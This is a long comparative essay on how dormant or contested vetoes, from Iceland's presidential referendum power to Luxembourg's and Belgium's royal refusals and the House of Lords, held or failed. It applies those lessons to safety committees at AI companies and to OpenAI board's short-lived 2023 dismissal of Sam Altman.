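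Even then, management would have to show that the people who gave up the right were entitled to do so. Delaware courts are wary of directors who limit their successors' powers. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), the state's Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence because it would have stopped a newly elected board from using one of its powers for six months. By the same reasoning, a few passive committee members should not be able to give up a safety veto for all their successors.

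A company veto will rarely lapse in law through disuse alone. It is much more likely that someone will amend it away, as Anthropic did with its broad promise to pause training, or that the committee will keep a valid right that nobody expects it to use. An amendment is easier to detect, at least if the company publishes its rules. An old veto's survival in the documents is only mildly reassuring, since management may have left it there because it never got in the way.

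## Which dormant vetoes were used again, and why did they hold?

In Iceland, Scotland and Australia, office-holders used powers that had gone unused for between 23 and almost 75 years, and their opponents failed to undo the result. Nobody had ever used any of these three powers before, whereas Canada's disallowance was a familiar power that Ottawa revived in 1937 after about ten years without use. The three cases are harder tests in one respect, because opponents of a power with no precedents can argue that it was never meant to be used, or that it has since lapsed by custom. Opponents in all three countries made similar arguments.

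### Iceland's president and the media law

Since the republic was founded in 1944, Iceland's president has had a veto that lets them force a referendum on a law but not block it themselves. Under Article 26 of the constitution, a bill that the president declines to confirm still becomes law, but it must go to a referendum "as soon as circumstances permit" (English text in *ICELAND*, from Mexico's Electoral Tribunal). If voters reject it, it becomes void.

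Iceland's first four presidents never refused to sign a law, though they had occasions to. In January 1993, more than 30,000 people petitioned Vigdís Finnbogadóttir to refuse the law that took Iceland into the European Economic Area. She signed it, and her deliberate choice was better evidence that the power had lapsed than decades of routine signatures.

Her successor, Ólafur Ragnar Grímsson, used the power in 2004 against a law limiting who could own newspapers and broadcasters. Critics thought Davíð Oddsson's government had aimed the law at one businessman, the owner of the retail group Baugur. Parliament passed it in late May by 32 votes to 30, although polls found that about 80% of the public opposed it, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Presidential Election, 26th June 2004*.

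The government attacked the veto before Grímsson had cast it. Oddsson argued that any refusal would be invalid because the president's daughter worked for Baugur. The Mail & Guardian reported that the justice minister called a veto "an attack on the parliamentarian foundations of the republic". Some lawyers doubted that the presidency had a real veto. They argued that a minister would have to agree to the refusal, because under another clause the president exercises power through ministers.

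On 2 June, the President of Iceland announced he would not ratify the bill. He argued that parliament and the nation had moved too far apart on an important subject and that the voters should settle it, but he gave no opinion on the bill's merits. This was a shrewd way to use a power for the first time, because his opponents had to explain why the public should not vote.

The referendum never took place. The government first prepared for one, then proposed in July to repeal the law and pass a milder version in the same bill, which would have made the vote unnecessary. The opposition accused the government of cheating the voters, and protesters gathered outside parliament. Later that month, parliament repealed the law without replacing it.

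The repeal counts as a success for the veto because the law disappeared and Grímsson kept both his office and his power. If the government had passed its milder version, it would have bypassed him. But because the law was repealed, neither a court nor the electorate had confirmed his reading of Article 26, and eight years later Iceland Review (2012) still described the decision as controversial among politicians and legal scholars. The veto also hurt him politically. He won re-election in June 2004 with about 86% of the valid votes, but around a fifth of those who turned out cast blank ballots, which many people took as a protest.

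### The Icesave referendums

Grímsson's next two refusals, both over Icesave, left much less doubt. Icesave was an online savings business run by an Icelandic bank that collapsed in 2008. Britain and the Netherlands compensated their own savers and wanted Iceland to repay the two governments. At the end of 2009, Iceland's parliament voted 33 to 30 for a law guaranteeing the repayment.

The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Referendum on the Icesave Agreement Law, 6th March 2010* reports that campaigners brought Grímsson a petition against the law with 56,089 signatures, and that within days it had more than 60,000, about a quarter of the electorate. He refused to sign the law on 5 January 2010. This time, pressure also came from abroad. The Irish Times' *Iceland president vetoes bank bill* reported that the Dutch government was "very disappointed" and that part of a Nordic loan to Iceland would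 probably be late.

On 6 March, about 98% of valid votes went against the law, on a turnout of 63%. The 98% overstates the strength of opposition, because negotiators were already discussing better terms with Britain and the Netherlands, so hardly anyone had a reason to vote for the old ones. The prime minister did not vote.

The following year's vote was a fairer test, because the new agreement cut the interest rate from 5.55% to roughly 3% and parliament approved it by 44 votes to 16. In February 2011, Grímsson refused to sign this one too. About a week later, *National referendum on Icesave bill held on 9 April* (Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2011) gave the date of the vote and cited Article 26 as the reason for it. It contained none of the 2004 argument about whether the power existed. Just under 60% of voters rejected the agreement, on a turnout of 75%.

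The cheaper deal is some evidence that the veto had practical force. Foreign governments that had insisted on the earlier terms offered Iceland better ones once its voters could reject a deal, though Iceland's finances and the passage of time may also have helped. Grímsson did not go on to veto every contested law. In 2013 he signed a law cutting fees on fishing companies despite a petition against it with about 35,000 signatures. He left office in 2016 without using Article 26 again, and his successor, Guðni Jóhannesson, did not use it in his eight years as president.

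### Section 35 of the Scotland Act

The Scotland Act 1998 created the Scottish Parliament but kept some subjects, called *reserved matters*, for the UK Parliament. Section 35 lets the Secretary of State for Scotland, a UK minister, stop a Scottish bill from going to the monarch for assent on either of two grounds. The first covers defence, national security and international obligations. The second requires that the bill modify the law as it applies to reserved matters, and that the minister have "reasonable grounds to believe" that this would harm how that law operates. The minister has four weeks from the bill's passage to block it, and must identify the provisions at fault and give reasons. If the minister doesn't act in that time, the bill can go ahead.

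No minister used section 35 until 17 January 2023, when the Secretary of State, Alister Jack, blocked a bill to make it easier for people to change their legal gender. The Scottish Parliament had passed it the month before by 86 votes to 39. The bill would have lowered the minimum age from 18 to 16 and removed the need for a medical diagnosis. Jack blocked it mainly because he expected it to interfere with equality law across Britain.

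The Scottish government took Jack to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court. Its senior law officer, the Lord Advocate, argued that ministers in 1998 had presented section 35 as a last resort. The existence of the power was supposed to make the two governments consult each other, so that it would never be needed. This deliberate reliance on anticipated reaction failed here. A UK minister sent Edinburgh a list of concerns two weeks before the final vote, but according to the Lord Advocate nobody had raised the possibility of a section 35 order while the bill was going through. An unmentioned power that had never been used evidently did little to make the Scottish government change its bill.

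In December, Haldane (2023) upheld the order in *Opinion of Lady Haldane*. She refused to consider the ministers' statements from 1998 because courts may use such statements only to interpret unclear laws, and she found nothing unclear in section 35. The two governments' written understanding about consulting each other was a political agreement that courts do not enforce. She noted that nobody had used the power before and gave that fact no legal weight.

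Section 35's conditions limited Jack, since Haldane accepted that an order made purely because of a policy disagreement would be unlawful. But they also protected him, because the argument in court was about whether he had met them. A minister with an unlimited veto would have had to defend the veto itself. Haldane could describe section 35 as part of the constitutional settlement because it came with preconditions and a deadline. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more freedom than Jack had, since it can halt a model that has passed every test, but in court it would have fewer conditions it could show it had met.

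The court also applied a lenient standard to the veto holder. Haldane asked whether Jack had acted rationally on the material he could gather in four weeks, not whether he was right. She wrote that "others may have reached a different conclusion on the same material", and she found some of his reasons weightier than others. A judge who had to decide whether the bill would do harm might have ruled against him.

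The ruling gave Scottish ministers a reason to comply without conceding that Jack had been right. The Scottish Government's *Section 35 judicial review* announced that they would neither appeal nor withdraw the bill, and that they would happily discuss changes if the UK government said which ones it could accept. The offer came a year too late for this bill, but proposers make such offers once they believe a veto will be used.

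The block also stayed in place after a change of government in London. Wilson (2024), in *Ian Murray*, reported that the new Labour Secretary of State would keep it, and no second order followed in the two years after the first. In April 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled that a gender recognition certificate does not change a person's sex for the purposes of the Equality Act. Wightman (2025), in *Gender Recognition Reform and the Supreme Court*, argues that this removed much of the reason for the order, yet the order was still in force that May. The Scottish Parliament can end the block by amending the bill and approving it again, which would give the Secretary of State another four weeks to object. Until then, nobody has to renew the veto or show that its reasons still apply.

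### The dismissal of Gough Whitlam

The Australian case involves a reserve power to dismiss a government, not a veto over a bill. Under section 64 of Australia's constitution, ministers hold office "during the pleasure of the Governor-General", who represents the monarch. No governor-general had dismissed a prime minister since federation in 1901, although a state governor had dismissed the premier of New South Wales in 1932.

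In October 1975, Australia's opposition used its votes in the Senate to delay the budget and demanded that the Labor prime minister, Gough Whitlam, call an election for the House of Representatives. Whitlam had a majority in the House and refused. The government would soon run short of money, and each side expected the other to give way.

Whitlam had recommended the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, for the post the year before and assumed that he would act only on ministers' advice. Kerr consulted the chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, who advised him in writing that he had the power to act. On 11 November Kerr dismissed Whitlam without warning. He appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, as caretaker prime minister, on condition that Fraser get the budget passed and call an election.

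The Senate passed the budget that afternoon. The House voted no confidence in Fraser by 64 to 54 and asked for Whitlam to be reinstated, but Kerr dissolved both houses before receiving the Speaker. The Speaker appealed to Elizabeth II. Her private secretary replied that the constitution gave these powers to the governor-general and that she would not intervene. In the election on 13 December, Fraser's coalition won 91 of the 127 seats in the House.

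Kerr's use of the power can be read as confirming it. The officials around him obeyed, and the man he had appointed then won an election by an enormous majority. Australians left section 64 unchanged when they amended their constitution in 1977. On this view, the decades without another dismissal are a sign of success, because prime ministers and Senate majorities know how such a crisis can end and avoid starting one. No Senate has since forced a federal government to the point of running out of money.

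The other reading is that Kerr's fate would deter later governors-general from using the power again. Demonstrators followed him to public events, many Labor supporters shunned him, and he resigned in 1977. The government then offered him a post as ambassador to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, but he gave it up after an outcry and spent years living abroad. The election result may not have been an endorsement of the dismissal, since voters were also judging Whitlam's handling of the economy.

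The readings are compatible. Kerr's dismissal of Whitlam made any future dismissal more likely to hold, but made later governors-general less likely to attempt one. Later prime ministers could therefore have been more or less worried about dismissal than in 1974, and no dispute since has been severe enough to show which.

### Monaco's refusal to legalise abortion

A recent case from Monaco looks similar, except that the power was not dormant. In May 2025, the elected National Council voted 19 to 2 to allow abortion up to 12 weeks. In November, the government announced that the proposal would go no further, and Prince Albert II confirmed that the decision was his. New Lines Magazine's *A Royal Veto Keeps Abortion Illegal in Monaco* calls the decision a royal veto.

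Strictly, the prince refused a proposal rather than a finished law. Under Articles 66 and 67 of the Government of Monaco's *Constitution of the Principality* (1962), he alone can initiate legislation, and the Council can only propose it. The government then has six months either to turn a proposal into a bill or to "interrupt" the process and publicly explain why. If it misses the deadline, the proposal automatically becomes a bill. Monaco Tribune's *Abortion in Monaco* (2025) reports the head of government's main argument, that a right to abortion would conflict with Catholicism's place as the state religion.

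The government had interrupted proposals before. It stopped one in December 2005 because parts of it were unconstitutional, and a joint working group then drafted a text both sides could accept, according to the Journal de Monaco, the official gazette. The abortion decision is mainly useful as a contrast because it held without outside support. In a survey, 80% of respondents favoured legalisation, and no court or referendum had endorsed the decision. Albert did not need an outside ally because he actually governs.

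### What helped the vetoes to hold

Each holder could point to a relatively clear text. Icelandic lawyers disputed the meaning of Article 26, and many Australians thought that convention had narrowed section 64 to almost nothing. The wording still mattered because opponents had to argue from custom, or from what politicians had once intended, against a sentence that anyone could read. Opponents in Edinburgh lost their case for that reason.

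In Iceland and Australia the dispute also went to the voters, and in Scotland it went to a court. Neither side controlled the voters or the court. Grímsson, Jack and Kerr could all be accused of putting their own judgment above an elected parliament's, but Grímsson and Kerr could answer that the voters would decide, and Jack that a court could review his reasons. Their opponents could then accept the decision without giving in to the person who had blocked them.

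It also matters whether a veto blocks the action while it is under review. Jack's order stayed in force while the court considered it, whereas a law that Iceland's president refuses still takes effect and remains in force unless voters reject it. The Icelandic arrangement is tolerable for a law because voters can cancel it, but it would be useless against the release of an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

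The holders were also hard to remove quickly. Iceland's parliament needs a three-quarters majority to put a president's removal to a referendum, and if the voters side with the president, parliament is dissolved. Scottish ministers had no say over who was Secretary of State. Kerr was the most exposed, since Whitlam could ask the Queen to replace him. Her private secretary had told Kerr that she would dislike such a request but would in the end have to follow the prime minister's advice. Kerr later defended his failure to warn Whitlam partly by saying that a warning might have led each of them to try to remove the other first. When the proposer can dismiss the veto holder, the holder has a strong reason to act by surprise, which rules out the threats and negotiation that make most vetoes useful.

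These vetoes may have held because they were popular, and clear texts and independent judges may have made little difference. Icelanders opposed the laws that Grímsson refused, Australians voted heavily against Whitlam, and Scottish polls found more opposition than support for the gender bill's main changes. Monaco is the exception, but its prince has far more power than the other three veto holders had.

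Three or four cases chosen because the veto held cannot show which of these explanations is right. They suggest conditions to look for, but do not prove that any of them is necessary or sufficient. Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg also had a written power and an office from which nobody could easily dismiss him, yet parliament took the power away within months, so it is risky to rely on those two conditions.

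## What happens to a veto after a failed attempt to use it?

Luxembourg's parliament abolished Grand Duke Henri's veto after he tried to use it, but a failed veto can have milder consequences. Opponents may reduce it to a power to delay, leave it in the law but unused, or bypass it once and leave the power unchanged. A safety committee considering its first veto would want to know which of these outcomes it was risking.

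### Abolished: Luxembourg in 2008

Under Article 34 of Luxembourg's constitution, a bill passed by parliament lapsed unless the Grand Duke approved it within three months, according to *Projet de révision de l'article 34 de la Constitution* (2008), an opinion from the Conseil d'Etat, the state's legal advisory body. In practice, his approval had become a formality, according to the same opinion.

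In 2008, a bill to legalise euthanasia split Luxembourg's parliament almost evenly. Before the final vote, Grand Duke Henri, a devout Catholic, made it known that he would not sign it. TIME's *Luxembourg's Monarch Steps Back On Euthanasia Bill* quotes him as citing "reasons of conscience". The prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, whose party opposed the bill, said he understood the Grand Duke's problem but that a law parliament had passed must come into force, BioEdge reported.

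On 3 December, the government proposed an amendment under which the Grand Duke would proclaim laws but no longer approve them. Eight days later, parliament passed it on a first vote by 56 to 0 with one abstention, according to JURIST's *Luxembourg parliament limits monarch's legislative role* (2008). Members on both sides of the euthanasia debate agreed that the Grand Duke should not decide the matter. The amendment took effect in March 2009, after a second vote, and the euthanasia law followed within weeks.

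The amendment removing Henri's veto was itself a law, so under the old rules it needed his approval. He could have vetoed it, but he signed it.

The Conseil d'Etat did not oppose the change but disliked the haste. Parliament had made the constitution easier to amend in 2003, and the Conseil counted at least ten amendments since then, including this one. Removing the veto took just over three months. *In Luxembourg, modernized constitution comes into force* (Wiss, 2023) reports that a broader reform of the constitution, proposed in April 2009, did not take effect until July 2023.

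The dispute also put the Grand Duke's office at greater risk. *La monarchie constitutionnelle* (Meyers, 2019) describes a draft of the broader reform that would have let parliament treat a Grand Duke as having abdicated if he failed to perform his duties. Meyers, who had chaired the parliamentary committee on constitutional reform, explained that a head of state must not be able to stop the state from working by refusing to act.

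### Norway's break with Sweden in 1905

Norway and Sweden had separate parliaments and constitutions but shared a king and a foreign policy run from Stockholm. For more than ten years, the Norwegian parliament, the Storting, repeatedly voted for Norway to have its own consular service, and King Oscar II refused each time, according to the Royal House of Norway's *Withdrawal from the union*. Based on those years alone, his veto would have seemed strong.

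In May 1905 the Storting passed another consular bill, expecting King Oscar to refuse it. Norwegian ministers had already written their resignations. When Oscar refused the bill on 27 May, they resigned, but he would not accept their resignations because he could see that nobody else would form a government.

The Storting used that admission against him. On 7 June it declared that a king who could not provide a government had stopped functioning as king of Norway, so the union under him had ended. Sweden demanded a referendum, in which 368,208 Norwegians voted to leave the union and 184 voted to stay. Both countries mobilised troops before they reached a settlement in September. Oscar gave up the Norwegian throne in October.

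Norway kept the royal veto but replaced the king who held it with a Danish prince. The Conseil d'Etat noted in 2008 that Norwegian laws still formally required royal approval. Norwegians had objected mainly to a king who used the veto to protect a union they no longer wanted.

The veto also helped the Storting by giving it grounds for a break that it might have struggled to justify otherwise. A chief executive who wanted to get rid of a safety committee could use the same tactic by submitting a popular product that the committee would almost certainly block.

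### Cut down to a delay: the House of Lords

Until 1911, the House of Lords could reject any bill, though by convention it did not block taxes or spending. In 1909, the Liberal government proposed the "People's Budget", which raised taxes on land and high incomes. On 30 November the Lords rejected it by 350 votes to 75, arguing that voters should decide.

The election of January 1910 was inconclusive. The Liberals lost their majority but stayed in office with the support of Irish and Labour members, and the Lords then passed the budget. By that point, the government wanted to end the veto itself. A second election in December produced almost the same result. George V had privately agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the opposition if necessary, and in August 1911 the Lords gave in.

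The Parliament Act 1911 limited the Lords to delaying bills that deal only with tax or spending by one month, and most other bills by two years over three parliamentary sessions. A second Act in 1949 cut the longer delay to one year over two sessions. In practice, that delay is at least 13 months, according to the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024). The Lords kept an absolute veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years, so the Commons cannot postpone an election on its own.

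The 1911 Act, which first weakened the Lords' veto, made it much easier to weaken it again in 1949. The Lords twice rejected the 1949 bill, but the Commons used the 1911 Act to pass it without them. Some lawyers doubted that the government could use the Act to extend the Act's own powers, until Britain's highest court accepted this in 2005. The Labour government had wanted the change because it feared the Lords would block its plan to nationalise the steel industry. The steel bill eventually passed without needing the new Act, according to UK Parliament.

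### What has the Lords' power to delay achieved?

Since 1911, only seven Acts have become law without the Lords' consent under the rules for ordinary bills. The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* counts three more bills that the Lords accepted when the government brought them back a second time. A delay can matter a great deal if circumstances change before it ends, though these figures make the Lords look fairly weak.

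Irish Home Rule was one of the seven. The Lords delayed it until 1914, and it was then suspended during the war and never came into force.

The House of Commons twice approved a bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales, by majorities of 55 and then 23. In the Lords, a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments, and the bill ran out of time when the session ended in spring 2026. Supporters brought back an almost identical bill and suggested using the Parliament Acts if the Lords stalled it again, according to ABC News' *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying* (2026). But on 11 September the Commons itself rejected the new bill by 286 votes to 270, *Assisted dying bill's defeat is a victory for human dignity* (Zhu, 2026) reports.

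The Lords never voted the bill down, but their delay gave the Commons time to change its mind. The delay may not be the only reason it did, because support was already shrinking before the bill reached the Lords and the government had let members vote as they liked. A determined government with a secure majority would probably have won the second vote.

The value of a delay therefore depends on how long the proposal stays worth pursuing. A government can wait 13 months for a law it expects to last for decades. OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra on sale within about two months, so a two-month delay might have made releasing the original pointless. A safety committee with only a suspensive veto could in effect block a product permanently, if management could not rename it and submit it again. But management also has more reason to fight a delay when it is rushing to match a competitor.

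### Left on paper: Saskatchewan in 1961

After the last failed attempt to use it, the Canadian power of reservation survived in law but not in practice. On 8 April 1961, Frank Bastedo, the lieutenant-governor of Saskatchewan, approved the other bills the province's legislature presented to him but reserved Bill 56 for the federal government to decide. The Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan (1961) recorded the bill as an Act "to provide for the Alteration of Certain Mineral Contracts".

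Bastedo doubted that the bill was valid or in the public interest. According to Jackson's biographical entry on him, Bastedo had not consulted the federal government. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker's cabinet soon approved the bill by order, and no lieutenant-governor has reserved another bill since.

It is hard to say how much of that disuse Bastedo caused, because the power had already gone unused from 1937 until he tried it. But later lieutenant-governors learned from him that a federal government might approve a reserved bill even if the lieutenant-governor had serious doubts about it.

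Bastedo kept his office. Reservation only works if the federal government is willing to refuse the bill, and he could easily have avoided his mistake by asking before he acted in public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also depends on a higher body, since the Foundation's board can change the committee's authority. Committee members would be wise to find out how that board would vote before they order a halt that management intends to fight.

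### Lord Byng's refusal in 1926

Canada's best-known dispute over a reserve power was about whether to call an election. In 1925, Prime Minister William Lyon Mackenzie King's Liberals won fewer seats than the Conservatives, but he stayed in office with the support of smaller parties. In June 1926, when the House of Commons was about to censure his government over a customs scandal, King asked the governor-general, Lord Byng, to dissolve parliament and call an election.

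Byng refused because he thought the Conservative leader, Arthur Meighen, should have a chance to govern first. King resigned and Meighen took over, but within days Meighen lost a vote in the House and had to ask for an election himself, which Byng granted. King campaigned against the governor-general's interference and won in September.

That autumn, Britain and its dominions agreed that governors-general like Byng represented the monarch, not the British government. King had pressed for the change, but it did not remove the power to refuse a prime minister's request for an election. Canadian governors-general still have that power, though none has used it since.

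Byng had a respectable constitutional argument, and his decision held on the day he made it, but it failed because Meighen could not command a majority in the House. In 2017, Judith Guichon, the lieutenant-governor of British Columbia, also refused an election to a premier who had lost the confidence of the legislature. She turned instead to John Horgan, who had a bare majority through an agreement with the Greens and governed for three years. A refusal is much safer if the person making it has a workable alternative, which OpenAI's directors also needed in November 2023.

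### Worked around: Belgium in 1990

King Baudouin of Belgium spent months telling politicians that a bill to legalise abortion under certain conditions worried him. Parliament passed it anyway on 29 March 1990. The next day he wrote to Prime Minister Wilfried Martens that his conscience did not allow him to sign it. *L'article 93 de la Constitution belge et l'impossibilité de régner du roi* (Behrendt and Vrancken, 2018) reprints the letter. In it, Baudouin asked whether freedom of conscience applied to everyone except the king, but he accepted that he must not block parliament and invited the government to find a legal way out.

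Martens found one in a clause about kings who are unable to reign. Its drafters had probably been thinking of Britain's George III, who became mentally ill. Ministers had used it in 1940, when the Germans captured Baudouin's father, Leopold III. On 3 April, with Baudouin's agreement, the ministers declared him unable to reign, took over his powers and signed the law themselves. Two days later, parliament restored him, with no votes against but more than 90 abstentions.

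The Los Angeles Times' *Belgian King Back on Throne but Future Remains in Doubt* reported that some experts thought this was an abuse of the clause, because in their view a king could lose his powers only through physical or mental incapacity. Baudouin was healthy and had objected to one bill.

Martens promised a permanent solution to the problem, but none followed. Belgian laws still need the king's signature. Behrendt and Vrancken write that people now understand the signature as confirmation that parliament followed the correct procedure, and no longer as the king's personal agreement. Baudouin remained king until his death in 1993, when huge crowds mourned him.

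The power remained intact but had little practical force, because any later government facing a royal refusal would know that ministers had got around one in two days. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India was a similar workaround, except that the joint safety board had not agreed to it in advance.

### What decides how a failed veto ends?

| Case | Reason for refusing | Could opponents change the rules? | Where voters stood | Result |
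|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg, 2008 | Personal conscience | Yes, within about three months | Polls showed over 70% support for the law | Parliament abolished the veto |
| Norway, 1905 | The union's shared foreign policy | Not legally on their own, but they acted anyway | Almost all voted to end the union | Norway replaced the king and kept the veto on paper |
| House of Lords, 1909 | Voters should decide on the budget | Yes, after threatening to create new peers | They kept the government in office twice, without a majority | The Lords could only delay most bills |
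| Canada, 1926 | The opposition should have a chance to govern | Only slowly | They returned the prime minister whom Byng had refused | The power remains, but no governor-general has used it since |
| Saskatchewan, 1961 | Doubts about validity and the public interest | They did not need to | No public vote | The power remains, but nobody has used it since |
| Belgium, 1990 | Personal conscience | Only after an election | No public vote | Ministers worked around the king |

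The comparison between Belgium and Luxembourg is the most informative because the two cases were so similar. Baudouin was Henri's uncle, and both were Catholics who each refused, on grounds of conscience, to sign a law about life and death. Luxembourg had copied the first sentence of its clause on royal approval from Belgium's 1831 constitution. But Belgium could amend its constitution only after dissolving parliament and holding an election, while Luxembourg needed only two votes in parliament. This gave Belgium's ministers good reason to look for a workaround, whereas Luxembourg's could permanently end the need for the monarch's approval.

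Other differences may also have mattered. Luxembourg's government had seen the Belgian solution and the criticism of it, and might have preferred an amendment even if amending had been harder. The comparison should still worry safety committees, because AI companies are more like Luxembourg than Belgium, and a board can often rewrite a committee's powers at a single meeting.

Public support also affected the result. Oscar faced a nearly united country, and Byng's opponent won an election partly by campaigning against him. The Lords, who kept a power to delay, faced a government that had lost its own majority but could still form one with its allies. An AI company has no electorate that can settle such a dispute, so the outcome would depend more on its directors, employees, investors and regulators.

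An objection based on personal conscience seems to protect the person who holds a veto more than the veto itself. Baudouin and Henri both kept their thrones, because opponents could respect their consciences and let the laws take effect without their approval, but Henri still lost his veto. If a member of a safety committee says she can't in good conscience approve a model, management can sympathise, excuse her from the vote and ask someone else to approve it. If she says instead that the safeguards fail a published requirement, excusing her does not answer the objection.

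Some of these veto holders had no good way to back down. Henri could only approve a law or refuse it, and Oscar had refused the consular service so many times that accepting it would have looked like surrender. OpenAI's committee can take milder steps, such as asking for more data, requiring another safeguard or delaying a release for a few weeks. Management can comply with these without admitting defeat, and the committee can learn how much resistance to expect before it tries to block a model permanently.

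### Why do failed vetoes seem so common?

These failures became famous because they happened in public. If Belgian politicians had changed the abortion bill after Baudouin expressed his concerns privately, he would have had no reason to write his letter, and few people would have heard of the dispute. A veto that succeeds in private leaves little evidence for historians, so a list of public attempts will make vetoes look more dangerous to use than they are.

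Some failures also go unrecorded. A veto holder may object in private, learn that the proposer will not compromise, and drop the matter. The Hansard Society writes that the Lords often back down because they know the Commons can eventually pass a bill without them, and that nobody can accurately estimate how often this happens. A failure rate calculated from public cases is therefore unreliable.

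The evidence about AI companies has the same problem, since the public learned only through a lawsuit about the two delays that OpenAI's committee requested.

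## Did the failed dismissal of Sam Altman weaken OpenAI's board for good?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

Altman's dismissal is the closest public test of whether a nonprofit board can overrule management at a frontier AI company, because it is the only known case in which such a board acted against a chief executive who fought back. The directors were not vetoing a model, and nobody has shown that they were trying to stop a particular release. The case still matters for safety vetoes because dismissal is the penalty a chief executive risks by ignoring an order to halt a release. That threat only works if the board can make a dismissal last.

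### Five days in November

The board had six members on Friday 17 November. Two were Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, who was also OpenAI's president. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. These four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples.

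The directors told almost nobody in advance. GeekWire, drawing on court documents, reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, learned only the night before that she would be interim chief executive. She called Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Brockman and several researchers resigned that day.

By Saturday, a planned sale of employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion was in doubt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). By that evening, Microsoft had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues.

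On Sunday, Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters, but the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati as interim CEO. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reversed Altman's dismissal, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The figure came from people close to the events, and the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature was genuine (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Sutskever signed too, which left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner holding out.

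They reached a deal on Tuesday. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director, and he accepted an inquiry into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor as chair and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was soon set to go ahead again.

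### What WilmerHale concluded

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond to their concerns, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

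WilmerHale's lawyers were working for directors whose appointment Altman had negotiated, which is reason for caution about the findings that favour him. The findings that favour the old board are easier to trust, because the new board had little to gain from them. The lawyers accepted that the old board had the power to dismiss Altman and that its public statement accurately described its reasons.

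OpenAI's new board returned Altman to the board when it announced the results of the investigation. Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators "resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

### What the witnesses added

Lawyers in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He did not think it was feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". So the board had the power to dismiss Altman throughout that year, but Sutskever saw no chance of using it. A chief executive with influence over appointments could indefinitely prevent a board from using that power.

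Sutskever then wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her account with the other people involved. One section concerned the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through it. He called the dismissal "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

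At the 2026 trial, Toner testified that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour that included Altman's "resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). She and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman has said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, and that the launch was a research preview of existing technology. He also rejected the trial testimony that he was dishonest. But Murati testified that he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

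This testimony makes WilmerHale's finding about safety less reassuring. The directors may not have been worried about any particular product, but they did not trust the information they would need to judge one. A board that distrusts its information can't use a safety veto well, even if nobody disputes that it has one.

The trial did not settle which account was right. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

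### Why a lawful dismissal did not hold

No court overturned the board's decision. The directors gave way because they were at risk of having almost no company left to govern.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to quit believable. Quitting in protest normally costs an employee their salary and any shares they have not yet earned. At Microsoft, OpenAI's staff could have kept their boss and most of their colleagues, and Microsoft had calculated that the total cost, including matching their pay and unearned shares, would be about $25 billion. Nadella testified that the worst outcome for him would have been for these people to join a competitor, so Microsoft had good reason to make the offer whether or not it wanted the directors to lose.

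The investors also had money at stake, and some explored suing the board, though they never needed to. The share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back. The buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, an average of about $1.3 million per employee if employees had sold all of the shares. But Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own shares, and that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed.

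Nobody knows how many people would have left. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, especially when nearly everyone else has signed, and The Irish Times reported that the directors were at first prepared to test the threat. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. She was right in principle, since a nonprofit with a safety mission might sometimes do more good by closing a dangerous business. But much of OpenAI's business would have moved to Microsoft instead of closing, and the nonprofit's directors had no authority there.

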